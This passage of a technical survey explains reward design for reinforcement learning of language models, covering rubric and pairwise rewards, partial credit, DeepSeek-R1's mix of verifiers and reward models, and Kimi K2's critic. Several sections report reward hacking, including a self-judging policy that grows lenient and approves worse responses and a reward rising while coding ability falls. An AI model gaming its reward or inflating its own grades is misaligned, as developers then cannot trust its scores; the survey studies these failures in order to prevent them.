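where $b_{i,m}$ is the number of other rollouts that $i$ beats on criterion $m$. The newest criterion has a weight of 1/2 and the older ones share the other half equally. Suppose there are eight rollouts and three criteria. A rollout that beats seven others on the first criterion, five on the second and three on the newest gets $0.25\times\frac{7}{7}+0.25\times\frac{5}{7}+0.5\times\frac{3}{7}=0.64$.

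Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward is always 1/2. A judge that overrates every response equally therefore can't inflate the rewards. But the judge has to choose a winner even when two responses are equally good, which adds noise.

For health advice, the team used the same 13 general criteria for every prompt and added one every 50 steps. The team based these criteria partly on HealthBench's rubrics, so the experiment needs no experts to write criteria for each prompt but still benefits from what physicians wrote for the benchmark. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model on all of HealthBench and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated.

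| Reward | Full HealthBench | Validated subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Separate rubric for each prompt | +13.52% | +10.52% |
| Changing criteria, absolute scores | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| Changing criteria, pairwise comparisons | +14.60% | +25.38% |

The 14.6% and 25.4% are changes in the benchmark score, not the share of answers that were right or of comparisons that the trained model won. The table leaves the untrained model's score blank, so it is unclear whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. The paper's wording, that the method "improves over the base model by 14.6%", suggests they are relative. Jayalath and colleagues measured 39% for their Qwen 3 4B model on 500 HealthBench conversations. From there, a relative gain of 14.6% would lead to about 45%, close to the 43% that Compute as Teacher reached, while a gain of 14.6 points would lead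 to about 54%.

On either reading, the advantage over a separate rubric for each prompt is small on the full benchmark, at 1.1, and large on the validated subset, at 14.9. Pairwise comparisons contribute only 1.2 and 1.5 of the gains. They contributed more in fiction, where pairwise comparisons without changing criteria won 69.6% of contests against the original model, compared with 73.9% for the full method and 55.7% for changing criteria with absolute scores. Motwani and colleagues plausibly explain that it is easier to judge without a comparison whether a reply lists side effects than whether a story has a clear plot.

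The weighting could be risky for health advice. In the final 50 steps, clarity, the last criterion, has a weight of 1/2, while factual accuracy, the first, has a weight of 1/24. Three random orders of the criteria worked at least as well as the planned one for fiction, but mistakes in health advice can be dangerous in a way that mistakes in a story are not, for example when the dose is wrong.

### Partial credit, and a model that judges itself

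A response may meet only some of a prompt's requirements. *Soft-SVeRL*, by Dash, Clavier and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, gives the example of a request for two mystery books in a numbered list, with the author and a reason for each, ending with "Happy reading!" A response that omits only the authors meets four of the five requirements and scores 0.8. A response that only expresses a preference for science fiction scores 0.

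Partial credit provides a training signal even when no response is perfect. If a model meets each of five requirements 60% of the time, independently, it meets all five only 8% of the time. If only responses that meet all five earned a reward, 52% of groups of eight rollouts would earn none. Averaging the verdicts on separate requirements also reduces noise. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time, the standard deviation of its error is 0.3 for one verdict but 0.13 for the average of five independent ones. However, partial credit also lets the policy earn a high reward without ever doing the whole task.

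The team tested this on instructions that a program can also check, so they could see whether the judge's rewards improved actual instruction following. DeepSeek-R1 wrote checklists for about 56,000 prompts, and one of two open models from OpenAI judged the responses of Command R7B, a Cohere model. The team measured the result on IFEval, which has 541 prompts and automatic checks.

| Training reward | IFEval score (%) |
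|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.9 |
| Checklist, 20-billion-parameter judge | 84.2 |
| Overall verdict, 20-billion-parameter judge | 80.8 |
| Checklist, 120-billion-parameter judge | 85.0 |
| Overall verdict, 120-billion-parameter judge | 85.6 |
| Rule-based program | 88.9 |

The checklists recovered about 70% of the gain from the exact program. They helped the smaller judge but not the larger one, which could evidently keep track of all the requirements without them. The score also depended on the quality of the checklist. With the smaller judge, the score at step 200 was 75.1% using checklists from the starting model, 82.4% using checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% using the true requirements.

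Dash and colleagues then had the policy judge its own responses, which meant it could also raise its reward by saying "yes" more often. If it accepts the book list without authors, the reward rises from 0.8 to 1 but the list is no better. In the simplest version, the model became too lenient and its IFEval score fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. Being equally lenient towards every response would only have stopped the learning, so the fall suggests that the model's wrong approvals favoured worse responses.

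To stabilise training, the team also trained the model to judge responses, using labelled examples and selected responses from its own recent training. The team took several votes on each requirement and penalised generous grading. The best run scored 77.0% after 100 steps, 3.1 points above the starting model. The evidence for a real gain is weak, because this was the best of several runs and the standard error of one such score is nearly two points with 541 prompts. There is much stronger evidence that these measures prevented the fall, though they require labels.

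Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient but doesn't make it accurate. Dash and colleagues saw essentially no improvement when they used the starting model as a frozen judge. Motwani and colleagues did improve a model using a frozen copy of it as the judge, even with absolute scores on HealthBench. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so whether a model can usefully judge itself probably depends on how well it judges to begin with.

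### Programs for some criteria, a judge for the rest

An open-ended response can contain parts that a program could check. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics requires a dose of about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours. Once the dose in a response has been extracted from the text, a program can compare it with the dose in the rubric.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) use rubrics to score answers to questions about images rather than health. For each criterion that a program can check, a language model copies the relevant value from the response, and the program compares it with the target. The same model judges the remaining criteria.

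The method withholds the target value from this model when it extracts an answer, because the model might copy the target instead of taking the answer from the response. The model is never given the image, because it might work out the answer itself and give the policy credit for it, as the General Reasoner verifier did in the *NOVER* experiments.

The reward also has a gate that sets it to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion. In the paracetamol example, reply C's reward would drop from 0.66 to 0. The advantages would become +1.31 for A, +0.36 for B, −1.45 for C and −0.21 for D, so GRPO would now reinforce the brief safe reply and penalize the dangerous one most. Reply D would still be penalized only slightly unless its mistake also counted as failing an essential criterion.

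A further step spreads out close scores so that GRPO can distinguish between them. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 on one criterion become 0.50, 0.81 and 1. This can cause a problem because the gate also sets the reward to 0 when two or more essential criteria have scores of at least 0.5 but below 1. By the published formulas, a response that scored 0.95 on two essential criteria would get a reward of 0 if another rollout in its group scored 0.98 on both.

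A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on three datasets in turn averaged between 77.7% and 78.2% on 15 image benchmarks, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for ordinary RLVR, with gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points. For both methods, the team chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on those same benchmarks, which inflates both sets of scores. The team's separate audits are more relevant to other subjects. In those audits, program checks and hidden targets reduced the number of bad responses that the judge wrongly accepted, without making it less accurate overall.

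### Judge calls per rollout

Unlike a program's check, each rubric verdict needs a language model.

| Method | Judge calls per rollout |
|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards, one rating for the whole rubric | 1 |
| Rubrics as Rewards, separate verdicts | 7.5 on average |
| Compute as Teacher | 5 or more |
| Soft-SVeRL, book request | 5, or 40 with eight votes per requirement |
| Rubric Curriculum RL, eight rollouts | 3.5 with one criterion, 45.5 with all 13 |
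| Robust rubric rewards | 1, apparently |

Compute as Teacher also needs two longer outputs per prompt, one to merge the rollouts and one to write the criteria. The robust method's judge returns all its verdicts in one structured output, which is longer than a single yes or no.

Pairwise comparison takes the most compute because the judge compares every pair of rollouts on every criterion, and eight rollouts form 28 pairs. With one prompt per step, 650 steps of health training would take about 127,000 comparisons. The compute is manageable because the judge is a 4-billion-parameter model, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. A group of 64 rollouts would need 2,016 comparisons per criterion. Motwani and colleagues suggest a tournament, which would need roughly 400.

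### The same judge in training and testing

*Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o mini as the judge in both training and evaluation, and *Compute as Teacher* used GPT-4o for both in its main experiments. The same judge errors can therefore raise both the reward and the test score, as in Su and colleagues' experiments. HealthBench's physician-written criteria don't remove this problem, because the model still grades responses against them.

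This problem affects the comparisons to different degrees. In Gunjal and colleagues' second experiment, the fine-tuned model never trained against the judge, so its 20.4% is the least comparable figure. The model trained on overall ratings had the same judge as the rubric-trained models, but only the rubric-trained models were trained to meet lists of criteria, which HealthBench also uses to score answers. Some of their lead may come from this similarity between training and scoring.

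In one experiment, Jayalath and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, which had been the judge in both training and testing, with Llama models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the test. Llama 3.1 8B got 48% after training with a small Llama judge and 54% after training with a different 70-billion-parameter one. It had scored 38% with GPT-4o as the judge, so absolute HealthBench scores evidently depend a great deal on the judge. The larger training judge was also closely related to the test judge, so its six-point advantage, like the GPT-4o result, lacks an independent test judge.

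Gunjal and colleagues tested their judges on 3,027 pairs of health responses. In each pair, clinicians had approved one response, and o3 had made the other worse, for example by removing a warning. Judges of every size picked the approved response more often with a rubric, and small judges improved the most. This is evidence that rubrics help a judge notice deliberate damage. It is weaker evidence that they help with responses that a policy has learned to make convincing. Also, the approved responses were probably the reference answers from which the model wrote the rubrics.

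The IFEval results are more direct evidence against the objection because a program did the scoring. Command R7B gained up to 11.1 points on IFEval from a judge's rewards alone, so those rewards can teach a real skill. But that skill was following instructions that a program can check, such as to include a certain phrase or use a certain format. A judge is much more likely to miss a subtle medical error than a missing phrase.

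Human evaluation supports Motwani and colleagues' method for fiction. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and they showed no significant preference for longer stories. On one writing benchmark, three commercial and open models not used in training chose the trained model's writing between 59.2% and 69.3% of the time. These rates are below the annotators' 70.5%, so the automatic judges did not exaggerate the improvement in this case. The result doesn't show that physicians would prefer the trained model's health advice, because spotting a wrong dose in a fluent reply takes medical knowledge, while a reader can judge a story from the page alone.

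## Training runs that mix verifiers with learned reward models

Developers usually want one model that can both solve an equation and advise someone with a headache about paracetamol, so they train it on both kinds of prompt. The training program checks which dataset each prompt came from, then sends the response to either a verifier or a learned reward model. Both rewards update the same weights, so a fault in one can damage what the model learned from the other.

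Rubrics can score responses to prompts that have no verifier, but a preference reward model is an older option that takes less compute. It is a network trained on comparisons between responses, and it gives any response a single score without a reference answer or a list of criteria.

### Scores learned from comparisons

To train a preference reward model, a developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt and has a person or a language model pick the better one. If $s(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one, training usually minimises

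$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the first response is preferred. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0.2 gives 55%.

A learned reward model's training loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to all of them would leave the loss unchanged. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and a response that scores 7 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 3 on another. A verifier's 1, by contrast, always means that the response passed. This is the main reason the two kinds of reward don't combine easily.

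A reward model scores each response in one pass, while a rubric often requires several judgments. But the developer can't tell from a single score whether the reward model is responding to correct advice or to a confident tone.

### How DeepSeek-R1 routes its prompts

The report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the journal Nature later published as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes a run of this kind in detail. DeepSeek started from a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters and trained it in four stages:

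1. The team fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on prompts that a program could score.
3. It fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 contained reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. The last 400 steps added general prompts and learned reward models.

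For some reasoning prompts in the third stage, rules could not match responses to the reference answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compared them instead, and the team kept only the responses it judged correct. Because these responses were fixed training examples, the model being trained could not adapt to the judge over hundreds of updates, though a wrong verdict could still teach it a mistake.

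The team used these prompts for reinforcement learning:

| Prompts | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with the reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | Tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Correct multiple-choice option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Correct option or number |
| General | 66,000 | Learned reward models |

The counts are approximate, because another 8,000 bug-fixing problems and 12,000 safety questions described in the accompanying text may not be in the table. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, even though the pipeline included learned reward models.

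The reward depends on the type of prompt:

$$r=\begin{cases}r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{language}} & \text{for a reasoning prompt}\\ r_{\text{model}}+r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{language}} & \text{for a general prompt}\end{cases}$$

The format reward checks, among other things, that the model puts its reasoning between the right tags. The language reward is the share of the reasoning's words that are in the target language. The team added it because the model tended to mix Chinese and English.

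General prompts go to one of two reward models. The team trained the helpfulness model on pairs of responses compared by DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the responses in random order. The team averaged the verdicts, discarded pairs with only a small difference, and balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward model scores only the final part of the response, which the user reads, so its scores do not constrain the form of the reasoning.

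For safety, the team collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a second reward model that classifies each response separately. Its input also includes the reasoning, since harmful content could appear there too.

The helpfulness pairs record DeepSeek-V3's preferences, although the report describes the reward models as a way to capture human preferences. Any systematic preference DeepSeek-V3 has, such as for a certain layout, would pass into the reward.

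The helpfulness model has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, so it takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's software moves each model out of the processors' memory when its part of the step is finished. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 41,000 processor-hours in total, or $82,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes creating the fine-tuning data and training an earlier experimental model.

Scoring with a smaller judge would take little compute. Plesner and colleagues found that Gemma 4 26B used about half a second of H100 processor time to grade a medical response against a rubric. If DeepSeek's last 400 steps used 32 prompts and 16 rollouts each, as in the first round, they produced about 205,000 rollouts. A judge as fast as Gemma would need about 29 H100-hours to grade them.

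### Why the preference rewards came last

DeepSeek kept the learned rewards out of the first 1,300 steps because it found that longer training with them may lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the model getting better at the task. Its evidence is a plot from training with the helpfulness reward model, in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls.

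Training on helpfulness scores can affect the model's programming ability because the same weights produce both general responses and code. The reward model also learned from a fixed set of response pairs, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less similar to those in the set.

The plot covers one benchmark and doesn't establish that 400 steps is the right limit. Testing that would take several otherwise identical runs with, say, 200, 400 and 800 steps of preference rewards. The limit is best read as a cautious choice. The report describes the same caution for any task without a reliable reward, where human annotators supply examples for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lasts only hundreds of steps.

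The limit also restricts how much data can be used, since 400 steps at 32 prompts per step cover at most 12,800 prompts. Even if all of these had been general prompts, at least four-fifths of the 66,000 would have gone unused.

The table gives scores before and after each round of reinforcement learning. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, compares the evaluated model's responses with another model's. The Codeforces figures are competition ratings, and the other figures are percentages.

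| Benchmark | Before round 1 | After round 1 | Before round 2 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

The first round used only verifiers. It raised AIME accuracy by 15 points but had little effect on AlpacaEval, and Arena-Hard fell. The second round raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7, and the preference rewards in its last 400 steps probably produced most of that gain. The report doesn't give scores at step 1,300, just before those rewards were introduced, so this can't be confirmed. We also can't tell whether the last 400 steps reduced programming ability, because the Codeforces rating could have risen above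 2029 and then fallen back.

Arena-Hard is a favourable test for DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek-V3 compared the training pairs using the benchmark's own prompt format, so the reward model learned to imitate the kind of verdict that the benchmark uses. The benchmark's judge was a different model, which limits the overlap. Human votes offer some independent support. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place in January 2025 after an adjustment for style. However, the votes compare DeepSeek-R1 with other companies' models, not with a version trained without the preference rewards.

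DeepSeek published an ablation of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the reasoning in one language and left mathematics accuracy about the same, but slightly lowered the coding score.

### Rewards on different scales

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the same batch can use both a verifier and a reward model. The table shows four invented prompts with four rollouts each.

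| Prompt | Rewards | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, two right | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Mathematics, none right | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Advice, large differences | 4, 1, −1, −4 | +4, +1, −1, −4 | +1.37, +0.34, −0.34, −1.37 |
| Advice, small differences | 7.2, 7.0, 6.8, 6.6 | +0.3, +0.1, −0.1, −0.3 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

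If the program only subtracted the mean, the best response to the first advice prompt would get eight times the advantage of a correct mathematical answer, only because the reward model's scores are on a larger scale. Division removes this imbalance. The high scores on the second advice prompt don't inflate its advantages, because subtracting the mean removes whatever the four rewards have in common.

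But division also removes information. Under the preference formula, the reward model gives the best response to the first advice prompt a 99.97% chance of being better than the worst one. For the second prompt the chance is only 65%, which may be little more than noise. Yet division makes the two updates about equally strong.

Ties cause another imbalance. A verifier often gives every rollout for a prompt the same reward, and the prompt then has no effect. A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so nearly every general prompt produces a full-strength update. If a batch contains 16 prompts of each kind and half the mathematics groups are tied, general prompts provide two-thirds of the groups that train the model. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second round to avoid incoherent text. This may have increased the imbalance, because a lower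 temperature makes rollouts more alike, so more groups pass or fail together.

Normalising within a prompt can't balance rewards that have already been added together. Suppose all four rollouts for a hard problem are wrong but correctly formatted, and their language rewards are 1.00, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95. With the accuracy reward alone, the group would be discarded as useless. With the language reward added, the published formulas give advantages of +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Using a few more words of the right language then produces as strong an update as solving the problem would. This may have contributed to the lower coding score in DeepSeek's ablation.

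The same problem can arise with any secondary reward. Plesner and colleagues list style, consistency and response length as things a developer might reward besides correctness, and cite 2026 reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the secondary reward only to correct responses, or by normalising each reward separately and then choosing the weights. Neither remedy corrects a reward model that prefers the wrong response. Normalisation changes the size of an update but not how the reward model ranks the responses.

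### Mixing the prompts or training on them in turn

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: on mathematics only, on chat only, on one after the other, and on both together. The mathematics problems came from Numina, with proofs and multiple-choice questions removed, and a rule-based verifier scored the answers. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene scored the responses.

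The team used online direct preference optimisation (DPO) for these runs. DPO learns from one pair of responses per prompt, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the model makes the chosen response more probable, relative to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, than the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ scales this comparison. In the online version, the current model writes the responses for each step:

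1. The model writes several responses to each prompt in the batch.
2. For a mathematics problem, the program picks a random correct response and a random incorrect one. It skips the problem if all the responses are right or all are wrong.
3. For a chat prompt, it picks the responses with the highest and lowest scores from the reward model.
4. DPO updates the weights on all the pairs.

The rewards are used only to choose which responses form a pair, and their size doesn't enter the loss. When the model and the reference model are identical, every pair gets the same weight, whichever reward was used to choose it. DPO therefore avoids the problem of different reward scales, but not that of ties. The program skipped about half of the mathematics problems in each batch, so the team used 100,000 mathematics prompts and 50,000 chat prompts in the mixed run to get about equal numbers of usable pairs.

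The table gives accuracy for the mathematics benchmarks and scores from GPT-4o as the judge for the other two.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
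| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 12.4 points. Chat training after mathematics training lowered it by 25.4 points, to well below the untrained model's accuracy. This is stronger evidence of interference than DeepSeek's plot, because the runs share a starting model and an algorithm. Some of the drop may be due to formatting, since a model trained to score well on a reward model may stop writing its final answer in the form the verifier accepts.

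Mixing largely prevented the damage. The mixed model scored 1.4 points lower on MATH-500 than the mathematics-only model, a difference of about one standard error. The last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's training were similar, because they included reasoning prompts alongside the general ones. Using only general prompts in the final stage would be much riskier.

More surprisingly, when the chat-trained model then trained only on mathematics, its chat scores rose by 9.1 points on AlpacaEval and 11.9 on Arena-Hard. The team suggests this is because both benchmarks contain mathematics and programming questions, for which a verifier is a better guide than a reward model. Of the two orders, chat followed by mathematics gives a far better balance.

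Whether mixing improves chat is less clear. The paper's summary of the results puts the combined models ahead of single-task training on all four benchmarks, but no combined model beat mathematics-only training on the two mathematics benchmarks. The mixed model leads the chat-only model by 2.8 points on AlpacaEval and 6.7 on Arena-Hard. However, the chat-only model trained on 1,000 chat prompts for 1,500 steps, while the mixed run had 50,000 chat prompts and up to 15,000 steps, and the run that ended with chat had 100,000 chat prompts. More varied chat data and longer training could explain these gains even if training on mathematics contributed nothing. This objection doesn't apply to the run that ended with mathematics, which added no chat prompts.

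The choice of checkpoint may also exaggerate the damage to mathematics performance. For each combined run, the team picked the checkpoint with the highest average of the reward model's and verifier's validation scores. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, while a reward model's scores can vary by several units. If the team averaged them without rescaling, a gain of 2 in the reward model's score would outweigh a fall in accuracy from 60% to 35%. Differences in scale can therefore affect when developers stop a mixed run, as well as the training itself.

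The chat scores depend heavily on the judge. The chat-only model's AlpacaEval score was 62.8 with GPT-4o but 83.1 with an older version of GPT-4. The mixed 8-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama on AlpacaEval, by 65.6 to 43.5, although the larger model was ten points better on MATH-500. Part of a gain that large probably comes from features of style that judges and reward models both favour.

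Response length is one such feature. Athene's scores favoured longer responses, so chat training lengthened them over time. Mathematics training could shorten them, and with some settings they became very short and accuracy fell. Mixing the two kinds of prompt might limit both effects, though the team didn't test this separately.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried one base model and one ratio of prompts in the mixed run, and they acknowledge that the best recipe is still unknown. They compared DPO with GRPO on each task separately and found similar results, but didn't repeat the mixing experiment with GRPO. Their results therefore don't show how well GRPO's normalisation works when the two rewards share a batch.

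### A critic that learns from verified prompts

DeepSeek limited the number of steps because its reward model stayed the same while the policy changed. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, tried to keep the judge up to date instead. In its 2025 model Kimi K2, the policy also acts as the judge, which the company calls a critic. The announcement by Kimi, Moonshot's product line, and a separate summary of the technical report, *Kimi K2*, describe the main steps:

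1. Moonshot fine-tunes the model on a mixture of public and internal preference data, so that it can judge responses.
2. The model writes responses to general prompts, such as requests for a research report.
3. The same model, acting as critic, evaluates these responses against rubrics, and its judgments supply the rewards.
4. The model also responds to mathematics and programming prompts, which verifiers score.
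5. The scored responses from step 4 continue to train the critic, which then judges the next responses to general prompts.

The fifth step uses prompts that have a verifier to improve the critic, which scores responses to prompts that don't. Suppose the current policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the verifier accepts three. Pairing each accepted solution with each rejected one gives 15 pairs in which the better solution is known. If the critic scores the wrong solution higher in some of them, a developer can train it on the correct ranking. These pairs need no human labeling, and they include the policy's latest writing patterns, including any that have begun to cause errors in the critic's scores.

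This could delay reward hacking. If the policy learned to sound certain whether or not it was right, the verified pairs would include confident wrong answers, and the critic could learn not to reward a confident tone. It would then be less likely to overrate a research report written in the same tone.

The correction only covers faults that also appear in verified responses. A critic can learn from mathematics to notice a step that doesn't follow, and this may help it judge a financial report. But it won't learn from mathematics to notice that the report omits a cost the reader needs to know about, or that a reply to a grieving person is too brisk, so the policy could still exploit the critic on these points. The policy and the critic also share weights, so they may have the same gaps in knowledge.

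Dash and colleagues' experiments with Command R7B support part of this design, since training on labelled judgments was among the measures that kept the self-judging model's score from falling. But those labels were for the same kind of task the model was learning, whereas Moonshot relies on judgment transferring from mathematics and programming to open-ended writing. Its announcement includes no comparison with a frozen critic, which would measure that transfer.

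*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) tests whether a critic can temporarily replace the verifier when training models to propose ideas for improving machine-learning programs. Verifying an idea means running the experiment, which is slow. In one test, a frozen 35-billion-parameter critic supplied all the rewards for GRPO. It predicted several times whether each idea would improve the result, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The reward was +1 if "improve" won the vote and −1 otherwise.

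The critic's rewards still provided a useful signal, most clearly on a graph-generation task. Taking more votes per idea improved results on that task and on one about the effects of mutations, and the team settled on 16 votes to balance reliability against compute. This is encouraging for domains where verification is possible but expensive, since a developer could check a few ideas and let the critic score the rest. It is weaker evidence about research reports or health advice, where no experiment could have established which response was better. The runs that compared numbers of votes also lasted only 40 steps, a tenth as long as DeepSeek trusted its preference rewards.
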